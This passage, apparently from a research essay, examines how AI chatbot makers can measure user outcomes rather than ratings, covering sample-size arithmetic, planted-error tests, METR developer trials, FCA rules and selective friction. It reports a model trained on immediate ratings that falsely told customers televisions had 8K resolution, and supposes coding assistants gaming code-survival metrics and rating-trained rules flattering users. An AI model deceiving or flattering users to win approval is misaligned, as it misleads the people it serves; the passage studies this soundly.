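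Friction threatens surrogacy for the reason just given, and it also threatens comparability. Most past changes to a chatbot probably made its answers better or faster, so ratings and good decisions rose together. Data from those changes are a poor guide to a change that moves the two in opposite directions. Platform experts at a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues similarly thought that an index worked well only for experiments of the same class, and that using one from notification tests to judge a ranking change could be very misleading. At the music service Pandora, researchers used a 21-month experiment with the number of ads to check predictions made from ordinary user data. The predictions were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

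A team could try to repair the index by adding a measure of checking, such as how often users reject the AI's suggestions. But the forcing designs in the meal experiment also seem to have made people reject more of the good suggestions, so a rise in rejections could mean better or worse decisions. To tell which, the team would need past experiments that recorded the real outcome. Sigerson and colleagues say that learning the index from experiments alone requires at least as many of these experiments as the index has measures, and that many organizations have too few. Even for Bing's sessions per user, a better surrogate than the number of queries, long tests were needed to establish its value. Surrogates can therefore reduce how often a company measures outcomes, but they can't remove the need to measure them.

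### What it costs to check outcomes

A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people a team must observe in each group:

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of people who do well, averaged over the old and new versions, and d is the smallest change the team wants to detect. When d is small, p is close to the old version's share. The 16 comes from the usual standards for a test, a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d. To meet both, d has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between the groups, which is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Squaring 2.8 and doubling the result gives roughly 16.

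If half of all users decide well and the team wants to detect an improvement of one percentage point, the rule gives

n = 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² = 40,000

A large company can easily show a new version to 40,000 people, but if it can check the outcome for only 2% of users, it needs 2 million people using the new version and another 2 million for comparison to get 40,000 outcomes per group. Detecting a one-point change in a 50% retention rate also takes 40,000 people per group, but the product records whether each of them came back, so the groups don't need to be larger. This is one reason teams fall back on ratings and return visits. Only a minority of users rate anything, but teams can collect those ratings without finding out what happened to the users afterward.

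The 2% also need to be chosen at random. If the team relies on people who choose to report their outcomes, and friction annoys some users enough that they don't, it will be comparing different kinds of people in the groups with and without friction. Nextdoor had neither problem, since its reviewers could read the posts without knowing which form the author had used.

Larger effects can be detected with far fewer participants. In *Pausing, reading, and reflecting*, Farghly, Hayes and colleagues (2022) planned an experiment on investment websites and calculated that 750 people per group would be enough to detect a change of 7.2 percentage points from a baseline of 50%. The rule of thumb gives about 770 per group.

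A team that knows in advance which of the AI's answers are wrong can test a design on those answers with a few hundred volunteers. In the meal experiment, the forcing designs raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 56% to 57% across all questions, and from 8% to 27% on the questions where the AI was wrong. If each person answered one question, the team would need about 39,000 people per group to detect the overall difference, and 64 per group to detect the difference on the wrong answers.

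### Planting wrong answers

Buçinca and colleagues planted wrong answers in their study, and Ghosh and colleagues planted flawed plans in theirs, so both teams knew where the errors were. A company could do the same by giving a panel of volunteers tasks with AI answers, some of them deliberately wrong, and counting how many mistakes people catch with each version of the product. Airports do something similar with baggage screeners by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans.

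Counting only the mistakes people catch favors designs that make people suspicious of every answer. A chatbot that began every reply with "this is probably wrong" might score very well. The team also has to count how often people reject correct answers, then weight both results by how often the AI is wrong. Otherwise it might ship a design like those in the meal experiment, which would make people less accurate overall if the AI were rarely wrong.

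When the AI was right, forcing lowered the share of people who found the ingredient from about 72% to about 67%. By the rule of thumb, it takes nearly 1,400 people per group to detect a drop of that size, compared with 64 for the gain. A study with a few hundred people will therefore usually detect the benefit of friction and miss its harm. This is the reverse of the bias in a product test, and anyone who runs a small study to make the case for friction should allow for it.

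People may also behave differently in the test than in real use. They will probably look harder for mistakes if they know some were planted, or if mistakes are common, and three of Ghosh and colleagues' five tasks had a flaw. Most people would stop looking if a chatbot were wrong one time in fifty. Planting rare errors in the live product would solve that, but the company would be misleading its customers, which is hard to defend for anything that matters. For example, it shouldn't give anyone a wrong dose of medicine as a test, even if it corrects the error a minute later.

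The quality of a planted error depends on the person who invents it. A team could instead use real mistakes that its AI made and somebody later discovered. This would still leave out undiscovered mistakes, which are likely to be the hardest to catch.

### Asking again once users know the result

When a user rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation about which television to buy, they haven't yet seen the television, so they are rating an expectation that the chatbot helped to form. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on such ratings teaches a model to raise people's expectations, since that is easier than giving good advice. It proposes asking for the rating after the user has seen the consequences.

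The researchers first tested this with simulated customers. A small language model acted as a chatbot advising on three products, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot could see the features, so the customer had to ask about them. The researchers then scored each customer's decision. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. The score for buying a suitable product was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scored 1.

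When the researchers trained the model on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the true value of the decisions fell below zero. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. None of the three televisions had it, but the model claimed that two did. A model trained on ratings given after the outcome correctly said that none had it. That answer leaves the customer with no television and more shopping to do, which is the same kind of friction as telling someone they may be wrong about a quarrel.

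Next, 200 people each tried one of the two kinds of model and rated the chatbot right after deciding. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once buyers knew the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
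| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A product team that relied on the first row would see no difference between a chatbot that misled its customers and one that didn't. If the gap of 0.05 is real, a test with about 6,400 people per group could detect it, and the team would ship the misleading chatbot. About 26 people per group would be enough to detect the much larger gap in the second row.

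Hindsight worked this well partly because the question had a definite answer that arrived at once. During training, another language model played the customer and simulated what happened after the purchase. Liang and colleagues show mathematically that hindsight feedback generally reduces the problem even when the simulation comes from the AI's own model of the world. The chatbot gains nothing by distorting a forecast that doesn't depend on what it told the user. But the forecast can still be wrong. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact, but a simulation of whether someone will be glad to have left their partner is mostly guesswork. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough where consequences unfold over many steps.

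The design also misses some of the harm friction can do, because people who bought nothing got no further information and never found out if they had passed up a good product. A chatbot that talked everyone out of buying would cause little visible regret. Similarly, when an annoying extra step puts people off a sensible decision, they will rarely know what they missed, and their later ratings won't reflect it.

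A real company would have to wait for real results and persuade people to come back and report them, so it would face the problem of the 2% again. Some people also never learn the result. The Claude users who had apparently adopted a false belief still rated those conversations above average.

### Whether the code is kept

Programming looks like the easiest place to measure outcomes instead of approval, because the code that results from each decision stays on record. The GitHub Copilot team counted how many suggestions programmers accepted. It could instead check how much of the accepted code is still in the project after, say, a month.

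In a hypothetical example, two versions of a coding assistant each make 1,000 suggestions. Programmers using the ordinary version accept 400, of which 240 are still in the project a month later. The other version makes programmers read each change before accepting it. They accept 340, of which 270 are still there after a month. The second version has a lower acceptance rate, but more of its code is kept. The number of suggestions kept also falls if friction makes people reject good code, whereas a count of planted errors caught does not.

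However, code can survive because nobody has noticed a bug, or because it is so tangled that nobody dares to change it. Good code can also be deleted when a prototype has served its purpose. The measure also ignores how long the programmer spent, so by itself it would favor checking no matter how much time it took.

Counting merged code, meaning changes that a project has formally adopted, goes partway toward measuring outcomes. The research group Epoch AI took 7,524 changes merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository from April 2025 to June 2026 and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each one without AI. By these estimates, a small but growing share of contributors' working days produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. This method is better than counting lines, since a thousand lines of boilerplate get little credit, but it doesn't measure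 whether the work was worth having.

*AI-driven Software Development* (2026) rejects the amount of generated code as a measure of success and suggests measuring delivery time, defects, security, maintainability and developer satisfaction instead. The first few of these can worsen sharply while output rises. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes records that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output.

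Those records don't come from an experiment, and teams that use a lot of AI may also be rushing for other reasons. If AI use causes the pattern, part of the apparent saving is work shifted from the person writing the code to the person reviewing it, and the writer's thumbs-up wouldn't reflect that.

### Sixteen programmers, and then fifty-seven

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how long developers took to complete tasks with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. Afterwards the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

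The trial used tools from the first half of 2025, so it is weak evidence of how useful AI is to programmers now. It is relevant here because the programmers misjudged their own speed at work they did every day. As in the Connect Four game, anyone who chose between the two conditions by asking users would have picked the one in which users did worse.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. It said that chance could explain either result. METR considered the data unreliable and thought the true speedup was probably larger.

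The experiment ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, even though METR paid $50 an hour and let them choose their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which METR didn't allow it. Another admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The experiment therefore left out the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

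A measure of outcomes can fail because people like a product too much to do without it. A test of friction could fail the same way if the people who most dislike a pause refuse the version that has one.

Asking people is still the easiest alternative. In a METR survey published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected the figure to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. A preliminary look at what respondents had published suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

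### A regulator that asks for outcomes

Companies could measure outcomes voluntarily, but those that did would bear an expense their competitors avoided. In Britain, financial firms must do so under the Consumer Duty, a set of Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rules that requires them to deliver good outcomes to ordinary customers and check that they are doing so. The FCA's *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes*, in force since July 2023, requires a firm to be able to tell whether its products meet customers' needs and offer fair value, and whether customers have the information to make "effective, timely and properly informed decisions". If one group of customers does worse than another, the firm must act.

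The FCA's *Digital design in customers' online journeys* (2025), a review of how a small number of lenders sign people up online, found that firms could rely too heavily on good online reviews as evidence that customers were doing well. It treated a lack of friction as a weakness where a pause would help someone think before borrowing, and suggested that firms use data they already hold to spot customers who rush past important information. The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), which included a survey of 56 firms, found that some firms were using conversion rates, the share of visitors who sign up or buy, as a proxy for outcomes. A lender could raise its conversion rate by removing warnings from its website.

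Monitoring outcomes has also led firms to remove friction. One firm in the 2026 review learned from customer feedback that people wanted an easier way to ask questions, and added a chat service. The average wait for a first response fell from 22 hours to under two minutes. Another found that customers were waiting to withdraw money because they had to post identity documents, and changed its checks. A launch rule based on outcomes should support both adding and removing friction, and these examples suggest that it can. However, the examples come from firms' own reports and don't establish that customers decide better because of the Duty.

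The regulator has also run its own experiments. Farghly and colleagues, who worked for the FCA, built a mock website for crowdfunding, where people invest small sums in young companies and can lose all of it. They assigned 4,008 people at random to one of five versions:

- an ordinary page
- a page with a short, clear summary of the risks and a prominent link to more
- the summary, plus two boxes to tick to confirm that they understood
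- the summary, plus two fields in which to type how much they were prepared to lose and that they had no protection
- the summary and typed fields, plus a personalized pop-up warning with a large button leading to more information

Everyone then answered six questions about the risks. The summary alone raised the chance of a right answer by 8.3 percentage points, from a baseline of about 55%. Adding the boxes and typed fields did not significantly improve on this. The pop-up version had the largest effect, at 14.1 points, but almost entirely because its button led more people to the extra information.

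People with the typed fields were 6.2 points less likely to finish the experiment, apparently because many made errors while filling them in. The tick boxes may also have done harm, since people who had to tick them were less likely to open the extra information than people who saw only the summary, perhaps because ticking a box felt like having dealt with the matter.

Participants weren't risking their own money, and the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Still, the regulator had hypothesized that friction would help, and it found that clear writing produced most of the improvement. Without the outcome test, it might have required every investment site to add tick boxes.

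The same approach applies to some AI products. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, collects examples of good and poor practice, and LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes it as a guide to applying the existing rules to AI. *The Mills Review*, a report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, argues that the outcomes-based approach is the right foundation and advises against rushing to write new rules. A bank whose chatbot recommends a loan therefore has to ask whether the customer understood the loan, regardless of how many people liked the chatbot. The Duty applies to financial firms, so someone who asks a general chatbot about a loan will usually not have this protection.

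### Gaming, and whose outcome counts

Companies can game outcome metrics too. A customer-service chatbot scores well on resolution rate if customers don't return within seven days, so it can raise its score by making the experience so tiresome that they give up. A tutor can drill students on the questions in the follow-up test. A coding assistant that learned to maximize how much of its code survives might write code that is hard to remove. Using several measures together helps, and so does changing them. One firm in the FCA's 2026 review reconsidered its targets at least once a year so that they didn't become too easy to meet.

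Ratings are easier to game than outcome measures, so the risk of gaming is a weak argument for going back to ratings. A company can get more thumbs-up through flattery, but to get people to catch more planted errors, it has to change how they read the answers. The change may be harmful, for example by making people suspicious of everything, but the company can check for this by including correct answers in the test.

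The objection that outcome metrics override what users want is harder to answer. The developers in METR's study may have preferred working with AI even when it saved them no time, because it was less tiring. One compared going back to working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone who knowingly chooses a slower but more pleasant way of working hasn't made a mistake, but a launch rule based only on hours would treat the choice as one. A student who wants to finish their homework and go to football also has a goal, even if it differs from their teacher's.

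Two of the proposals do fairly well at judging outcomes while leaving the choice to the customer. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase against what the customer had asked for, not against the researchers' own idea of a good television. Under the Consumer Duty's guidance, firms needn't remove the effects of risks that they reasonably believed a customer had understood and accepted.

It is easy to slip from measuring what people understand to measuring what they choose. Farghly and colleagues measured whether people understood the risks of crowdfunding. People can understand those risks and still choose to invest. The study also asked how much of £16,000 people would advise a friend to invest, and found that the pop-up version lowered the figure by about £597. Almost anyone would consider better understanding an improvement, but whether a smaller investment is one depends on the friend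 and on how the companies turn out.

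## Showing friction only where it is likely to pay

In the meal experiment, making people think before they accepted the AI's advice helped them when the AI was wrong and slightly hurt them when it was right. A product that slowed people down only when the AI was probably wrong, or when a mistake could do serious harm, might keep most of the benefit. Users would rarely see the extra step, so ratings and retention would hardly drop. Twitter's prompt about offensive replies worked roughly this way, with an algorithm picking out the few replies worth interrupting.

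### How good the detector has to be

Suppose a detector triggers friction on a share r of the AI's wrong answers and a share f of its right ones, and the AI is wrong on a fraction e of questions. With the gain of 19 points and the loss of 5 from the meal experiment, the average change in accuracy, in points, is

19er − 5(1 − e)f

Friction is therefore worthwhile when r/f is greater than 5(1 − e)/(19e). If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the detector must be more than five times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one. At an error rate of 1%, it must be about 26 times as likely, so a detector that is good enough for one model may not be for its more accurate successor.

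The table shows what would happen on 10,000 questions if the AI got 5% of them wrong and a hypothetical detector flagged 60% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones.

| | Friction on every question | Friction when the detector goes off |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | 10,000 | 680 |
| Right decisions gained | 95 | 57 |
| Right decisions lost | 475 | 19 |
| Net change | −380 | +38 |

Selective friction turns a loss into a small gain, with about 7% as many interruptions. Even with this fairly good detector, more than half of the interruptions occur when the answer is right.

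A team can sometimes decide where to add friction without a detector for wrong answers. When accepting bad advice does far more harm than rejecting good advice, friction on every question can be worthwhile even if the AI is rarely wrong. It is also usually easier to recognize that a question is about a drug dose than to recognize that the answer is wrong.

These sums assume that people react to an occasional interruption just as they react to a constant one, which may not be true.

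### Learning which help to show

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used an algorithm to work out from records of past decisions which kind of help suits which situation. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as a 31-year-old cook who wanted to become more flexible. The simulated AI was wrong about a quarter of the time, and there were four kinds of help:

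- no help at all
- an explanation without a recommendation, such as a note that pilates supports flexibility
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation

The algorithm chose among these using five facts: whether the person scored high or low on need for cognition, which of four considerations decided the question (intensity, goals, safety or a medical condition), whether the AI was right, how well the person had done on that consideration so far, and how well they had done on three opening questions. Together these make 64 possible situations, which the researchers call states.

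For each decision the algorithm received a reward of

(1 − λ)p + λd

where p is 1 if the person got the current question right, d is 1 if they later got a test question on the same consideration right without AI, and λ sets the balance between the two. With λ at 0 the goal is accuracy now, and with λ at 1 it is learning.

The training data came from 142 people who each answered 24 questions with randomly chosen help. Those 3,408 decisions covered 256 combinations of state and help, so each combination averaged only about 13 decisions.

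When the goal was accuracy, the resulting rule mostly showed the recommendation if the AI was right and withheld it if the AI was wrong. For people who scored low on need for cognition, the button was often as good a choice as no help, because they pressed it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for high scorers. When the goal was learning, the rule mostly gave low scorers explanations without recommendations, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

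Buçinca and colleagues tested these rules on new participants in two experiments, one with 316 people and one with 964. In both, people with the accuracy rule made significantly better decisions than people who always saw a recommendation and explanation. High scorers in the smaller experiment were 75% accurate, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone. Low scorers in the larger one were 77% accurate, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

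Learning was much harder to improve. In the smaller experiment, low scorers learned more with the learning rule than with the accuracy rule, but no more than people who always saw a recommendation. In the larger experiment, learning did not differ significantly between any of the rules, perhaps because people had fewer practice questions.

The two goals can also conflict. In the larger experiment, low scorers who always saw an explanation without a recommendation learned more than those who always saw both, but they also followed the AI's mistakes more often. People can find a misleading explanation convincing even when they have to think about it.

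Selective help did not lower ratings. In the smaller experiment, each group trusted the rule that worked best for it more than it trusted constant recommendations, but there was no such difference in the larger one. This is encouraging for the proposal because the better design might have passed a product test.

However, the system knew which of its recommendations were wrong. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic. It is especially so in this task, because a system that knew its choice between two sets of exercises was wrong could simply recommend the other one. The experiments show roughly what a perfect detector could achieve. Even then, people scored well below what was possible. Someone who followed every right recommendation in the smaller experiment, and got 59% of the other questions right unaided, would have scored about 88%.

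Using personality to decide who sees friction may not work well either. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people who followed the AI's mistakes early in a session kept doing so, but that need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, barely predicted which people would do this. A system might do better to track how each person uses its advice and adjust the friction during the session.

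### A second click

Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, tried a simpler rule that depends on the person's own ability. They recruited 100 people to answer 60 multiple-choice questions on US foreign policy, elementary mathematics, computer science and biology. Participants could click a button to see a language model's answer. On topics where they had beaten the model in a short quiz, some participants then had to confirm that they really wanted the answer by clicking a second button, which came with a message showing the model's average score and their own.

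People in the friction group consulted the model significantly less often, and their accuracy hardly changed, which shows that people can do without some of the help they ask for. Collins and colleagues interpret the result as a reduction in overreliance, but the evidence for that is weak because they couldn't tell whether someone who clicked to consult the model needed its answer. Some participants said they clicked out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had.

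The friction group also consulted the model less on biology, where nobody had done well enough in the quiz to get the second button. They rated the model lower on every topic and tended to rate themselves higher, so the unflattering comparison on one subject may have affected their view of the others. A selective step may therefore reduce usage well beyond the questions where it appears. Adding friction to 7% of questions could lead to much more than 7% of the usage lost when friction appears on every question.

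The quiz had only five questions per topic, too few to identify the people who are better than the model. Suppose the model gets 70% of questions right and a person gets 60%. That person has about a one in three chance of getting at least four of the five right, and would then read that they do better than the model even though they do worse.

This trigger has also become less useful, because today's best models would rarely do worse than a layperson on school-level questions. A rule that adds the second click only when the user is better than the model would almost never add it.

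### Watching how much people trust the AI

More recent work looks at the user's state of mind instead of their ability. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed invented patients. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, made a final decision, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

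Doctors' trust in the AI predicted when they would wrongly accept or reject its diagnoses. When they had disagreed with the AI at first, they switched to its wrong diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% of the time if it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then adjusted the help to the latest trust rating. If it was above 8, participants saw one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong, and if it was below 5, they saw reasons why it might be right. The table shows how this worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1, on the science questions where the participant and the model first disagreed.

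| | No adjustment | Adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong answer when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Rejected a right answer when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Right decisions when trust was high or low | 58% | 68% |

In the experiments with a simulated AI, reasons to doubt the answer usually helped less if participants saw them on every question. When the AI was also overconfident, people with high trust did worse if they saw these reasons every time than if they never saw them. A ten-second pause before the final decision also helped when trust was high, but the researchers didn't compare it with a pause on every question. Showing people with low trust a ten-second message that the AI was thinking made little difference.

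The groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople for each design. The bigger obstacle is that real products don't ask for a trust rating after every answer or tell users whether the answer was right. The researchers tried five methods of estimating trust from the record of each session. The best scored 0.5 at spotting low or high trust, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms.

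Triggering pauses when trust is high is also a problem for a company that judges its product by ratings. The people who trust a chatbot most are likely to be among its most satisfied users, so the pauses would go to the customers whose good opinion the company least wants to risk. And if the AI is much better than the user, high trust may be sensible.

### Letting users decide

Users may know better than any detector when they want to be slowed down. Chen and Gero tested six designs, each applied to every message with no way to turn it off, but their results still give some idea of which ones people would keep. The table shows the average change compared with ordinary ChatGPT, which took people about three minutes per paragraph. Frustration is scored on a standard workload questionnaire, ownership on a five-point scale, and recall from 0 to 1.

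| Design | Extra minutes | Frustration | Feeling that the text was theirs | Recall of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot only asks questions | 3.0 | +6.5 | +2.3 | +0.40 |
| Prompts of at least 20 words, with replies half as long | 3.4 | +7.6 | +1.9 | +0.23 |
| One sentence per reply | About 2 | +5.8 | +1.4 | +0.21 |
| Replies visible for 15 seconds at a time | About 2 | +7.5 | +1.2 | +0.29 |
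| Replies visible only while holding down four keys | About 2 | +5.7 | +1.0 | +0.23 |
| The user drafts an answer first | About 2 | +2.3 | +1.0 | +0.07 |
| No AI | 1.3 | +1.7 | +2.7 | +0.50 |

The design that asked people to draft an answer first, which hadn't clearly improved recall, was also the least frustrating of the six. In interviews, people named it second most often as the design that gave them the greatest sense of ownership, although their earlier ownership ratings had put it near the bottom. If users chose their own friction, many might choose the design that helped their memory least.

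People adapted to the designs in different ways. When the chatbot gave only one sentence per reply, some built a paragraph by asking for a thesis, then a claim, then evidence. When replies kept disappearing, some asked for shorter ones, and one participant said, "I just wrote it myself." Another participant met the minimum prompt length by pasting in the chatbot's earlier text.

When asked to design their own chatbot, many participants wanted to switch between being asked questions and getting direct help. One found questions useful for studying but wanted them to be optional for writing, and another wanted them while forming an argument but not when looking for facts to support it. Chen and Gero conclude that friction may work better as a set of tools people can choose to use than as a fixed rule. That seems right for people who know what they want, but someone who doesn't realize that an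 answer is wrong has no reason to use those tools.

Friction can also depend on what the user has just done. Joshi and Vogel's design, one of the 73 earlier designs that Chen and Gero reviewed, makes people who write a short prompt hold down the send button for longer. Anyone who has put in some thought hardly notices the delay, and the software doesn't have to predict whether the answer will be right.

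### Whether the AI can tell that it is wrong

A detector has to rank the AI's doubtful answers below its sound ones. Calibration, where answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, doesn't guarantee this. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) points out that a perfectly calibrated model can still give some wrong answers more confidence than some right ones. In the extreme case, a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide where to put the friction.

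Models can, to some extent, identify where friction is likely to help. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) describes a method in which a model questions its own answer and gives it only if its confidence passes a threshold. The method reduced wrong answers in all 15 combinations the researchers tried, though only modestly unless the threshold was high. Larger and newer models were not necessarily better at it, so a company can't rely on the next model to fix this.

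The mistakes that matter most may be the hardest to detect. One common method asks a model the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of doubt. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a way to mark the specific claims a model is unsure about, notes that this kind of uncertainty is lowest when the model confidently repeats the same false claim every time. A detector that relies on consistency would not flag those answers.

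A warning also helps only if people can act on it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which confidence scores made people's trust more accurate but not their decisions, because they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research review by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes two experiments that highlighted the least certain words in a model's output. In one, people researching cars more than doubled their accuracy when the model was wrong, and didn't find the product worse to use. In the other, programmers benefited only when the highlights instead marked code that probably needed editing.

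### What a missing warning tells people

A warning that appears only sometimes also changes how people read the answers without one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 people 24 news headlines, half of them false. For some participants, six of the twelve false headlines carried a tag saying that fact-checkers disputed them. These participants judged the tagged headlines somewhat less accurate than a control group did, and the untagged ones, including the other false ones, somewhat more accurate.

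David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that this reaction is "actually perfectly rational", because a headline with no tag might have passed a check. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. If a share a of its answers are right, and the detector catches a share r of the wrong ones and never goes off on a right one, the chance that an answer without a warning is right is

a / (a + (1 − a)(1 − r))

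If 90% of answers are right and the detector catches 60% of the wrong ones, an unmarked answer has a 96% chance of being right, so users are right to relax a little. The harm comes when they overestimate the detector. If they believe it catches 60% of the wrong answers but it catches only 20%, the chance is 92%, and they will meet nearly twice as many unmarked mistakes as they expect.

Explaining the labeling policy may not be enough, since *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), summarizing earlier work, reports that the effect persists after such an explanation. Pennycook and colleagues found a better remedy in a second experiment, which asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. When some true headlines also carried a "TRUE" tag, warnings on other headlines no longer made people more willing to share the untagged ones. A chatbot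 could similarly mark the claims that a person or program has checked, but the company would have to do the checking.

Uncertainty markers can also replace people's own checking. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), when a chatbot showed its uncertainty about the individual relations in an answer, users did fewer internet searches and opened fewer of the links it gave. They seem to have treated the markers as a substitute for looking things up, so a design meant to make people more careful removed some of the friction they had imposed on themselves.

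The headline tags increased people's trust in whatever had no warning, whereas the second button in the experiment by Collins and colleagues reduced it. This is probably because a tag concerns one headline, while the button's message described how often the model was wrong on a whole subject. A team that adds a selective warning therefore also has to test the answers without one, because trust in them could go up or down.

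### Wearing out the warning

Showing a warning all the time avoids false reassurance, but may not achieve much else. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot, some with a banner above the chat throughout. The most explicit banner, which disclosed the flattery and described its effects, slightly lowered people's ratings of the replies, but the banners had little effect on the chatbot's influence on them. A product test would have recorded the lower ratings without missing much benefit.

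Rare warnings should stay effective for longer, but they too become less effective with repetition. This happened with Twitter's prompts about offensive replies, even though nearly all of the replies they flagged were toxic. In the invented example with 10,000 questions, only 44% of the interruptions would fall on wrong answers. Someone who keeps stopping to check answers that turn out to be fine will reasonably stop checking, and the 19-point gain will shrink.

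### A rule trained on ratings

The algorithm used by Buçinca and colleagues pursues whatever goal its reward measures. They rewarded right answers, but a company could more easily use thumbs-up ratings, which it already collects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two possible responses to a question do as follows:

| | Thumbs-up when the AI is right | Thumbs-up when the AI is wrong | Good decisions when the AI is wrong |
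|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| Ask for the user's own answer first | 75% | 50% | 30% |

A rule trained on thumbs-up ratings would show the AI's answer immediately whether it was right or wrong, even with a perfect error detector, because users are happier with a wrong answer they haven't noticed than with being asked for their own answer first. A rule trained on good decisions would ask for the user's answer whenever the AI was wrong. Training on ratings that people give after they know the result, as Liang and colleagues did, would make the first rule behave more like the second.

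A rule trained on ratings might still keep some adjustments. Srinivasan and Thomason gave people reasons to believe the AI when trust was low and reasons to doubt it when trust was high. People tend to like the first and be annoyed by the second, so the rule could easily learn to reassure skeptical users and leave trusting ones alone. Srinivasan and Thomason warn that companies could use estimates of trust to manipulate people, but a company that only optimized for approval could do so unintentionally.
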